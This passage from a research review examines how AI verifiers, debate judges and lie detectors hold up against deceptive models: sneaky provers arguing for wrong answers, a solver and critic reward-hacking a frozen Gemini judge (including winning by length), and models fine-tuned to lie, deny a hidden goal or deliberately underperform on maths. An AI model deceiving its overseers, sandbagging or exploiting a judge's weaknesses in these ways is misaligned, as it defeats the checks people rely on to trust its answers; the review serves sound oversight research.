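Kirchner and colleagues also ran a test in which recognising the author could not help the verifiers, because every solution came from the helpful prover. They took up to 2,560 of its solutions to each test problem at the end of a round. They then assembled sets of *n* solutions to the same problem, half right and half wrong, and checked how often the verifier gave its highest score to a right one. They call this balanced best-of-*n* accuracy.

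The same model wrote every solution in such a set, with the same weights and prompt. A verifier that can only tell helpful from sneaky solutions would classify them all as helpful and do no better than picking at random, which gives 50%. Judge B would get 50% here even though it scored 95% in training. If the helpful prover got 80% of its solutions right and Kirchner and colleagues had not balanced correct and incorrect solutions, a random pick would be right 80% of the time, and the score would rise with the prover's ability.

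The test also becomes harder as *n* grows. With two solutions, the verifier has to score one right solution above one wrong one. With 64, 32 are wrong, and an unusually high score for any one of them is enough to make the verifier fail.

Accuracy on this test rose over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues conclude that the verifiers got better at judging correctness, but each round tested the new verifier on the new helpful prover's solutions. Those solutions became easier for people to check during training, so part of the gain may come from changes in the prover. Testing all the verifiers on the same solutions would settle this.

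Same-author testing has other limits. It removes the author as a clue, but other clues can still accompany wrong answers. A model that is struggling with a problem may ramble, and a verifier could mark down the rambling without finding the mistake. The wrong solutions are also honest errors, so a verifier might catch them and still miss a flaw that a sneaky prover has hidden. This test therefore complements the attacks, which use deliberate lies but can't rule out that the verifier is relying on some persistent sign of a sneaky author.

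One could also build the verifier's training data this way, and Kirchner and colleagues came close to doing so in another experiment. They dropped the roles and rewarded a single prover only for high scores until its accuracy collapsed, then trained the next verifier on that prover's right and wrong solutions. Over the rounds, the collapse generally came later and balanced best-of-*n* accuracy rose. But when they attacked these verifiers with sneaky provers, robustness improved in some cases and not in others. Removing the role as a clue was apparently not enough to make the verifiers reliably robust. Style may also have remained a clue. The prover became less accurate as it trained, so its later style would still have been associated with wrong answers unless right and wrong solutions were balanced at every stage.

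### How far the results reach

All the provers and verifiers came from the GPT-4 family. This was deliberate, since the definition of soundness only covers provers of the same kind as the helpful one. That may be enough for someone who wants to check answers from one particular model. However, the "new" attackers have new weights and rewards but share a starting point with the sneaky provers that the verifier trained on.

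The experiment used only one dataset, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as relatively easy, with quite standardised solutions. In the worked model, training pushes a judge to rely on the tell when the tell is more reliable than the judge's own reading. A verifier can read solutions to easy problems fairly well, so these results may be more favourable than they would be on hard problems.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced degenerate solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause.

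Tuning may also have exaggerated one of the results. Kirchner and colleagues chose the mixture of old and new solutions based on whether robustness rose over the rounds for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. They therefore partly selected for the rise at that size. They reused this mixture at other sizes, which makes the results for the larger verifiers more convincing.

The verifiers' growing resistance would be more impressive if the sneaky provers' lies also became subtler. In a pilot study, people got worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds. But the pilot had only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue is the more worrying explanation, because practice should have made people better. The main human study was much larger, with 75 people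 and nearly 16,000 judgements, but all of the trained prover's solutions in it came from the helpful role.

A separate check avoided the fatigue problem by having GPT-4 rate the validity of short portions of each sneaky solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. This suggests that later sneaky solutions were mostly sound with one local flaw. One printed late example fits this well. It works out the cost of painting three rooms and makes a single mistake, dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25. An early solution, by contrast, rambles about why someone would sell lemonade. However, another late example contains several mistakes, including giving November 11 days.

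### The decoupled game

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, changed the honest role's task to address a different problem: provers in the original game become less accurate than models trained only for correctness. They trained a solver for correctness and froze it. A "faithful translator" then rewrites the solver's solution to make it easy to check, and must keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong. A "sneaky translator" sees the same solution and the true answer, and must argue convincingly for a different answer.

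On test problems, the faithful translator was right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. A prover that Kim and Lee trained in roughly the original way was right 22.3% of the time. However, they changed several details of the original method, and they note that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low accuracy.

The change also makes the author a less reliable clue. If the faithful translator is right 57% of the time and the sneaky one never is, a verifier that accepts everything from the first and rejects everything from the second is right about 78% of the time. To do better, it has to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions within the faithful translator's output. In the original game, the helpful prover learns to be right, so its style becomes a more reliable clue as training succeeds. The decoupled game's benefit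 depends on a mediocre solver, though. If the solver were right 95% of the time, recognising the translator would again be 97.5% accurate.

Kim and Lee print one problem with solutions from both translators after eight rounds. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question is how many it lent in total. Both translators correctly work out 42 and 126, but neither shows the final addition. The faithful one gives 168 and the sneaky one 126, so a verifier has to do the addition itself to check the answer. The solutions also open differently, the faithful one with "Of course!" and the sneaky one with "Great!". One pair can't show whether these openings were habits. Kim and Lee could have checked with a discriminator, but they don't report one. The sneaky translator took more steps to succeed in the second round than in the first. However, they report no attack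 by a separately trained deceiver and no human study, so it is unknown whether their verifier depends less than the original one on who wrote the solution.

### Other verifiers that trained alongside a generator

Since 2024, researchers have trained many verifiers together with the models they check. Few of these training setups include a deceiver, and little published work tests the finished verifier on a deceiver it wasn't trained against. Several studies run an easier test, using ordinary mistakes by other models.

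Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest in *SPC*. They trained a critic that judges single steps of a solution, and a sneaky generator that turns correct steps into wrong ones. To check that an altered step was wrong, they had a language model finish the solution several times from both the original and the altered step. They kept the altered step only if the model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. In the data from games between the critic and the generator, the correct steps came from various language models and the wrong ones from the sneaky generator, so the critic could in principle have learned to recognise the generator.

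They then tested the critic on human-labelled steps written by other models, half of them right and half wrong. The sneaky generator wrote none of these steps, so recognising it could not help. The critic's accuracy on a benchmark called ProcessBench still rose from 70.8% before the games to 77.7% after two rounds, so it must have learned something that also applies to other models' steps.

The results are less reassuring on another benchmark, DeltaBench, which contains long, exploratory solutions from reasoning models, unlike the short ones in the critic's training. The games raised the critic's average accuracy from 54.9% to 60.5% but lowered the share of wrong steps it caught from 64.0% to 52.8%. The whole gain came from accepting more of the correct steps. For an overseer mainly worried about false acceptances, the critic therefore got worse on these unfamiliar solutions.

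The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench dropped from 76.8% to 72.0% when Chen and colleagues trained it on games between the improved critic and the improved generator. They suggested overfitting as a possible cause. The generator was winning only 13.2% of the games, so the critic may have had little left to learn from it. Training the generator against the earlier, weaker critic gave better data and led to the 77.7%. If the critic were learning to recognise its opponent, one would expect it to get worse on other models' mistakes during training. But a lopsided game could also cause the drop in other ways, and Chen and colleagues didn't test which explanation was right.

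In a similar design, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a judge on correct steps from a dataset's reference solutions and wrong steps from current and past versions of a generator trained to fool the judge. A step's source therefore predicts almost perfectly whether it is correct. They tested the judge by using it to guide other models through maths problems, and report that these solvers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with the best competing judge. A judge that had only learned to recognise its generator would have helped little in choosing between steps written by an unrelated model. But final accuracy also depends on the solver, and it doesn't measure how often the judge accepts a wrong step.

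Other projects train a verifier without a deceiver. In *RL Tango* (2025), a generator learns to solve problems while a verifier learns to predict whether it succeeded. One model writes both the right and the wrong solutions, so there is no dishonest author to recognise, and the verifier never faced an attempt to fool it, in training or afterwards. On ProcessBench, the verifier scored 43.9 on a measure that combines performance on faulty and correct solutions, slightly ahead of the best competing judge of similar size at 42.1. It also did better when the generator kept improving than when the experimenters froze the generator. They attribute this to more varied solutions.

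Training a generator and verifier together can create new signs that give away wrong solutions. *V₁* (2026) describes a single model that learns to write solutions and to compare them. If the training includes pairs of wrong solutions, the model may start writing empty or obviously wrong ones, because it can easily mark them as wrong and earn the verification reward. This makes the solutions easier to judge without improving the verifier.

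Some of the evidence for joint training comes only from the generator that the verifier trained with. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that a frozen verifier made more errors as its generator changed, while a verifier that kept being updated made fewer. In *CoVerRL* (2026), which trains without answer labels, the verifier learned to catch about 40% of the wrong answers that more than a fifth of the generator's attempts had agreed on. *CoVerRL* interprets this as a sign of transferable skill, but because the verifier trained with that generator, the result could also reflect familiarity with it.

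*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, notes that almost all the error rates it collected come from fixed sets of solutions, whereas a generator in training keeps changing. One verifier in the review rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. According to the review, nobody has directly measured how far tests on fixed solutions understate the number of verifier errors that a generator in training could exploit.

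For comparison, the verifier in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) was an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5 with no training on its opponent, the larger Sonnet 4.6, which was instructed to defend wrong answers to hard science questions. The verifier accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, or 18 of 198 when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model. Sonnet had no training against the verifier either, and the paper warns that its figures don't cover provers that adapt.

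## Training a new deceiver against a frozen judge

Sonnet, in the experiment above, was a fairly easy test because nobody had trained it to fool this particular judge. An adaptive deceiver, which trains against the frozen judge, is a harder test. OpenAI's sneaky-only attackers of 2024 were trained this way, but the idea goes back to the paper that introduced prover-verifier games.

### Finding the plus

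In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warned that a verifier could become accurate in training by detecting the prover's "tell". They therefore judged success by how well the verifier held up under attack, not by its accuracy in training.

The main task uses a picture of 10 × 10 pixels, each red or blue, which contains a single plus sign three pixels wide. The prover receives the whole picture and earns reward when the verifier outputs "blue" for the plus, whatever its real colour. The verifier earns reward for outputting the right colour, but it can only process part of the picture. It needs the prover's message to locate the plus, though it can ignore the message. The message is a list of 32 numbers, and the two networks learn a meaning for them during training.

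After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. If the plus was red, it sent the position of the patch most like a blue plus, and the verifier checked that patch and answered no.

In the second task, the prover sees a single bit, 0 or 1, and sends one of 16 symbols to the verifier, which sees only the symbol. The prover earns reward when the verifier answers 1. It cannot send the symbol "1" when the bit is 0, or "0" when the bit is 1. It can send any of the other symbols in either case, so none of them proves what the bit is. A reliable verifier answers 1 only when it receives the symbol "1".

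Anil and colleagues then froze the verifiers and attacked them in two ways. First, they kept training the prover against the frozen verifier. Second, they took the prover's message and adjusted its numbers directly, using a standard optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS, to raise the verifier's score for the prover's answer. The second attack is more powerful because it tailors a message to each picture, while a prover has to learn a general rule for writing messages.

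For comparison, they ran the same attacks on verifiers that had trained beside a cooperative prover, which always argued for the right answer.

| Task | Verifier's training partner | Recall, both attacks | "Precision", retrained prover | "Precision", optimised messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | Adversarial prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Plus | Cooperative prover | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Symbols | Adversarial prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
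| Symbols | Cooperative prover | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Recall is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. But a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero, because those claims count towards its precision. The second figure is probably specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, which is what the paper calls it in places. If so, the cooperative verifiers accepted every false claim in both tasks.

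These verifiers had no prior exposure to a deceiver, so learning to recognise one can't explain their failure. During their training, accepting the message always gave the right answer, and there was no training pressure to check it.

The near-perfect scores of the other verifiers partly reflect selection. In the plus task, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs, chosen by how well it resisted the optimised messages. In the symbol task, they trained until the frozen verifier's scores were perfect. This kind of training can therefore produce a robust verifier, but the results don't show how often it does. The plus task is also unusually easy to check, because a plus can only be in 64 places and a message can't change the colours in the image.

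### Why the verifier has to commit first

Theory also supports freezing the judge before training its opponent. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the problem.

Suppose the prover in the symbol task goes first and commits to a strategy. Its loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to the answer 1. If the prover always sends the true bit, the verifier gets every answer right, so the prover's loss is zero half the time, when the bit is 1, and infinite the other half. If it always sends a blank, the verifier can only give each answer a probability of 50%, so the loss is always 1. The prover therefore does best by sending nothing useful. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people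 can no longer tell what is true.

This result depends on the logarithm, which penalises a confident "no" very heavily. If the prover's reward were just the share of cases it won, it would win half with either strategy and gain nothing by using blanks.

Suppose the verifier goes first and commits to answering 1 only when it receives the symbol "1". The prover then gains nothing by sending a blank, so its best response is to send "1" whenever the rules allow, which is exactly when the claim is true. If the verifier committed to a weaker rule, the prover would exploit it and the verifier would do worse. Anil and colleagues prove that, when the verifier commits before anyone sees the problem and a fully reliable rule exists, the game is in equilibrium only if the verifier uses such a rule. The timing matters because a verifier that had already seen the problem could commit to the right answer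 and ignore the prover.

If both players choose at the same time, a reliable rule is still an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover completely. Anil and colleagues nevertheless trained this version because it takes much less compute. They then attacked the frozen verifier to check whether the result would also hold if the verifier chose first, since a successful attack means that it wouldn't.

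### A frozen judge in Google DeepMind's debate training

Developers also train a model against a frozen judge when they use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with a fixed model providing the rewards. The model in training can then learn to do whatever the judge rewards, whether or not the developers wanted it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind with competition-style maths problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small public model, which they never updated. It could solve about two thirds of the problems. The solver was a stronger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which started out slightly worse at the problems than the judge but soon overtook it. The judge ruled on each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of rulings in its favour. Kenton and colleagues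 used the true answers only to measure what was happening.

In the debate version, a critic read the solution and argued against it before the judge ruled. The critic was the same model as the solver but had a different prompt, and it received whatever share of the rulings the solver didn't.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, *FN* the correct ones it rejects, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects and *FP* the wrong ones it accepts. Then:

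MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth has an MCC of 0. Judge A from the worked model, which is right 80% of the time on both correct and incorrect solutions, scores 0.60 when half the solutions are correct. MCC is more informative than plain accuracy when most solutions are correct. If three quarters of them are correct, a judge that accepts a random 98% is right 74% of the time but has an MCC of 0.

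Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising, while its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. So the judge was accepting more solutions even though fewer of them were right. The solver had learned ways to sound convincing that had nothing to do with the mathematics, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training. Although the judge's weights never changed, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

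With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The two-point gain in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs without a critic and four with a critic, and had only one run with true answers. They put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

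They consider the stability more important in practice, which seems right because developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point. But this comparison isn't quite fair either. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver, so the solver had effectively trained less after the same number of steps. A judge may well last longer against an opponent that learns more slowly.

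The solver could also choose its own answer, so it wasn't strictly a deceiver. When Kenton and colleagues told it to give wrong answers, training led it to solve the problems correctly again despite the instruction, probably because that was an easier way to win. In this respect the experiment resembles OpenAI's attack that rewarded only the verifier's score. A model that had to argue for wrong answers might have exposed the judge's weaknesses sooner.

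### Failure without opponent recognition

This judge had never trained on the solver's outputs, so it can't have failed by recognising an opponent. The solver must have exploited biases from the judge's earlier training.

A frozen judge's failure against a new deceiver is hard to interpret. The judge may have relied on a tell of its old deceiver that the new one lacks. It may also have a general weakness that any persistent opponent would find. The difference matters to a developer because training on a wider range of deceivers could help with the first problem and not the second.

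As in the worked model, a judge of similar skill that never saw the old deceiver could serve as a comparison. If the same attack fools the finished judge much sooner than the comparison judge, training against the old deceiver may have made the finished judge worse. Neither Anil and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues made this comparison.

Kenton and colleagues also suggest that the judge's exploitable errors may be similar across all questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question. When the solver trained on true answers, it earned much higher reward on the training problems than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when it trained on the judge's verdicts, and stayed smaller when they cut the training data to a fifth. If the judge's errors are similar across questions, a model can learn to exploit a judge from a fairly small number of problems and then do so on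 any question.

### The critic that won by length

The critic also trained against the frozen judge and found a weakness faster than the solver did. The judge favoured longer text, so in early runs without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

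Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they didn't make the critic honest. One of its prompts told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the players to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict the players in some way.

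Brown-Cohen and Kenton are fairly relaxed about a dishonest critic, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. They are more worried about the word limit, since a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. They also note that the critic benefits from going second, because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will survive any criticism.

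In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's rulings were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its first assessment too rarely. Besides accepting bad arguments, a fixed judge can therefore fail to respond to good ones.

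They also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. This judge was easily swayed by whatever the critic said. Letting the solver reply helped. The judge's MCC held up best with a critique and a reply, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the ordinary judge, the reply had made no difference.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment with a similar design in which the judge did worse. It used a Qwen3-30B model as solver and critic, and its maths problems were easier. The critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they contained a mistake, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The solver's accuracy still rose. Kenton and colleagues point out that the solver could already do most of these problems, and they think this is why the experimenters handicapped it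 by cutting its reasoning short. The experiment shows that a solver can improve while its judge gets worse, so the solver's progress is a poor measure of the judge.

### A judge that agreed with its adviser

Some judges have a weakness so broad that an opponent hardly needs to search for it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) called the language-model judge in Khan and colleagues' consultancy experiments "way too exploitable" and said it believed the adviser about 90% of the time.

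If a judge agrees with its adviser in 90% of cases and the adviser is wrong in half of all cases, the judge must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers, so it can be right at most 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues' language-model judges were right 54% of the time in consultancies with the most persuasive advisers, compared with 76% in debates.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became less accurate as advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. Because the judge nearly always agrees with the adviser, it is hard to know how much of the decline comes from consultancy itself and how much from that particular judge, which weakens what looks like a strong argument for debate.

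Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, first tried to correct the judge's tendency to agree with an adviser. An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo agreed with their adviser 72% of the time, even before they trained the adviser to be persuasive. They retrained the judge on human verdicts from earlier studies so that it would start by treating an adviser as equally likely to be right or wrong. Then they trained one version of a small Llama model as a debater and another as an adviser, both against this judge. They did not train the judge on these models' arguments. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. It showed no clear trend as the advisers improved, unlike the decline that Khan and colleagues saw.

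Fixing the judge didn't remove its other weaknesses. The advisers still learned to win more often, from 36% of cases to about half, without making the judge any more accurate. To find out what they had learned, Arnesen and colleagues showed the arguments to a second judge, an ordinary GPT-4o. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for advisers, which suggests that the advisers had partly learned what convinces one particular judge. However, the advisers' win rates also varied less, which alone would tend to lower the correlation.

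Testing the lies from any attack on a second judge takes little extra work. If the successful lies fool only the judge that the opponent trained against, they probably exploit that judge's quirks. Lies that also fool unrelated judges are either good lies or exploit a bias the judges share.

Judges can agree too readily even when nobody has optimised the adviser or told it to lie. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had models answer programming and logic problems and then defend their answers to a weaker judge. The defence made judges more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Adding a critic that was free to agree or disagree lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models.

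The critic made no difference to the quality of the verdicts in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked much less for itself after hearing from the critic, accepting the critic's view instead of verifying it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but the result suggests that adding an opponent to a debate may not help an over-trusting judge, because the judge may trust the opponent too.

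### How much a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that the judge accepts some false arguments by producing examples. How much a failed attack proves depends on how thorough the search was. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier might accept false messages that are hard to find.

Suppose that one in a million of an attacker's false solutions would fool the judge. An attacker that tries 100,000 false solutions has about a 10% chance of finding one that fools the judge and being rewarded for it, so most such attacks will fail. But if developers later use the judge on 100 million false solutions of the same kind, they should expect about 100 to fool it.

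If the judge rejects all of 100,000 independent false solutions, the experimenter can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about three in 100,000 such solutions. This limit applies only to solutions like those in the test, so it does not cover an attacker whose new strategy produces different ones.

More computing power doesn't always make a search more thorough. Anil and colleagues allowed up to 300 steps to optimise each message, but the algorithm almost always stopped earlier because it could find no further improvement, so extra steps wouldn't have helped. Other starting points might have, because the algorithm changes its starting message gradually and can get stuck even if a completely different message would succeed.

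Something similar may have happened in the debate experiment. Kenton and colleagues had solvers and critics from different stages of training play each other. The solver stopped clearly improving after about 40% of training, and the critic after about 25%. The judge's MCC held up well beyond both points, but an opponent that has stopped learning puts little pressure on the judge, so the later part of the run is weaker evidence of robustness than the number of steps suggests.

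An experimenter can learn more from a failed attack by also running it on a judge that ought to fail. The same two attacks completely fooled Anil and colleagues' cooperative verifiers, so the attacks were at least strong enough to expose a verifier that doesn't check. Developers who use an attack to choose which version of a judge to keep, as Anil and colleagues did in the plus task, need a different attack to test their choice.

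Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws unless something else in the training prevents this. In every setup they tried, a single model training on the judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge. If they are right, a failed attack shows only that the judge can withstand that much optimisation, and developers should compare that amount with what the judge will face in use. A judge that survives 8,000 steps of attack may be good enough to check answers from a model that never trained against it, but using it as the reward for a training run ten times as long would be risky.

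The hypothesis can't hold for every possible judge. In the symbol task, a verifier that answers 1 only when it receives the symbol "1" is safe from any amount of optimisation, because the rules stop the prover from sending that symbol falsely. Debates about short stories have a similar but weaker safeguard, since software can confirm that a quote appears in the text. The judge still has to decide whether the quote supports the debater's answer, which the software can't confirm.

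## Lie detectors trained on some liars and tested on others

Training a new deceiver against a finished judge takes a lot of computing power. It takes less to collect several kinds of liar, train the judge on some of them and test it on the rest, as people who build lie detectors for language models often do. For example, they might train a detector only on models instructed to lie, then test it on a model that agrees with a user's mistake.

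A lie detector has a slightly different task from the earlier judges. It should not flag honest mistakes, because under a common definition a false answer is a lie only if the model believes it to be false.

### Asking a suspected liar unrelated questions

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a detector that never examines the suspicious claim. After the model has answered, they ask it 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. Some concern lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), some concern facts ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and some have no clear answer, such as a question in a made-up language. They reset the conversation after each question so one answer can't affect the next. A simple statistical classifier then turns the 48 answers into a probability that the model has lied.

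All the training lies came from one model, GPT-3.5, prompted to lie about factual questions. Some prompts were plain instructions such as "Give a false answer to the following question". Others contained examples of a speaker who thinks of the right answer and then decides to give a wrong one. Pacchiardi and colleagues used only questions the model could answer correctly without such a prompt, and only prompts that usually made it stick to its lies when questioned. They collected 1,280 lies and as many honest answers, and trained the detector on 70% of them.

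They then tested the frozen detector on liars that were not in its training data. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What was new | Liar | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Only the individual questions | GPT-3.5, told to lie | Almost 1 |
| Subject | The same, leaving out one subject at a time | Above 0.99 |
| Wording of the instruction | The same, leaving out one prompt at a time | 0.99 |
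| Scope of the lying | GPT-3.5, told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| Model | Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Model and training method | Four versions of GPT-3, fine-tuned to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Model and training method | Four versions of LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Model and training method | Five versions of LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
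| Motive and setting | GPT-3.5 playing roles with a reason to lie, such as a salesperson with a quota | 0.76 |
| Motive and setting | GPT-3.5 agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |
| Cause and setting | GPT-3.5 after examples whose answer was always "A" | 0.69 |

In 2023 this was an impressive result, and it surprised Pacchiardi and colleagues. The fine-tuned models had no prompt telling them to lie, so the detector can't have been reacting only to the wording of such prompts. But it did much worse when GPT-3.5 lied for some reason other than being instructed to.

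The 0.42 score comes from only about 60 questions, so the detector may just be guessing. An appendix table swaps the labels of the last two rows, so it is unclear which score belongs to which label. A version of the detector that used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", instead of only its answers, raised the two scores to 0.74 and 0.77.

### A tell that only some liars have

Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained detectors on each type of question separately. With only the ten factual questions, the detector scored 0.99 on new lies from the training liars but 0.53 on the role-playing liars. When GPT-3.5 was told to lie about one question, it often lied about the next one too, so a wrong answer about Venezuela was a sign that it had lied earlier. A role-playing salesperson who hides a dog's health problems has no reason to lie about Venezuela. With only the questions about lying,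 the detector scored 0.71 on the role-playing liars.

In a check close to a content edit, they took models that were answering truthfully and replaced the correct answers with wrong ones by hand. The detector still gave a low probability of lying, so it doesn't track the truth of an answer. Its score closely followed how likely the model was to lie in its next answers, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96. It flagged models that had received a lying prompt but had not yet lied. It could also miss a model that had lied and was then told to be truthful from then on.

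A lie detector should ignore honest mistakes, but an overseer who used it to decide whether answers are right would accept every sincere error. The detector also looks weakest against a model that lies once, where it matters, and is otherwise honest, which is probably how a competent liar would behave.

### Leaving out one group at a time

Pacchiardi and colleagues first tested their detector with a random split, so the same prompts and subjects appeared in training and testing. This measures how well the detector catches further lies from liars it was trained on. In leave-one-group-out testing, the experimenter sorts the lies into groups, trains the detector on all but one, tests it on the remaining group, and repeats this until every group has been left out once.

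Suppose a collection contains five kinds of liar, each with its own verbal habit, and a judge only memorises these habits. If the experimenter splits the data at random, the judge trains on all five kinds and might score 95%. If the experimenter instead leaves one kind out of training, the judge has not learned that kind's habit and scores 50% on it, whichever kind it is. Leaving one kind out does not reveal the memorising if all five share a habit, as with the related deceiver in the worked model.

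The groups also have to differ meaningfully. Leaving out the prompt "Answer the following question with a lie" changes little when "Give a false answer to the following question" stays in the training data. The score of 0.99 on unseen prompts may therefore be hardly more informative than the score on the random split.

Leaving out groups also shows how small the effective sample is. The five versions of LLaMA-7B differed only in learning rate and the length of their training dialogues, yet the detector's scores on them ranged from 0.46 to 1.00. The average is 0.85, with a standard error of 0.10 across the five versions, which more lies from the same models would barely reduce. Experimenters should therefore report the score for each group, especially the worst, because the average hides the version on which the detector did no better than chance.

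### Lies that models were trained to tell

Later tests with more kinds of lie were much less encouraging. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and others, 2025) includes lies that models were prompted to tell and lies they were fine-tuned to tell. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report in *Did you lie?* that the unrelated-questions method and probes both scored close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. Probes are classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its answers.

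Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then built their own test. They wrote 64 prompts that use pressure, role-play or direct instruction to encourage lying. They also fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One writes as though the user were a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions, but only when they are in English, and denies doing so.

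They trained the unrelated-questions detector afresh for each model, using ordinary prompted lies about science, so only the kind of lie was new in the test. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it passes) was 0.85 on the prompted lies and 0.50 on the trained ones. A standard probe's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A probe that Cooney and colleagues designed, which uses the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

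The hidden-behaviour models told a different kind of lie from the prompted liars, and they had learned it through fine-tuning. To separate these two effects, Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models with the instructions behind the gender models. The unrelated-questions detector and the standard probe stayed near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted versions, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the fine-tuned models.

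Part of the failure came from the threshold above which a detector flags an answer as a lie. On the trained lies, the standard probe still had an AUC of 0.75, so it usually gave lies higher scores than honest answers. But Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, and that threshold worked poorly for the new lies. Pacchiardi and colleagues reported AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, and admitted that some of their liars would need a different one. Finding the right threshold takes labelled examples of the new kind of lie, which an overseer usually won't have.

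*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It trained probes only on what it calls contextual falsehoods and tested them on falsehoods that models told about themselves. The AUC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. On eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, one of its probes had a median AUC of about 0.91. These AUCs are not directly comparable with the AI Security Institute's balanced accuracies. *Telling FIBS* also set a cut-off for each of the eight models using that model's own honest answers, which avoids some of the threshold problem. But the choice of threshold can't explain the whole difference, because the AUCs in Cooney and colleagues' test were only 0.62 to 0.75 for every detector except a judge that read the models' reasoning.

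### A detector that followed the content and some of the wording

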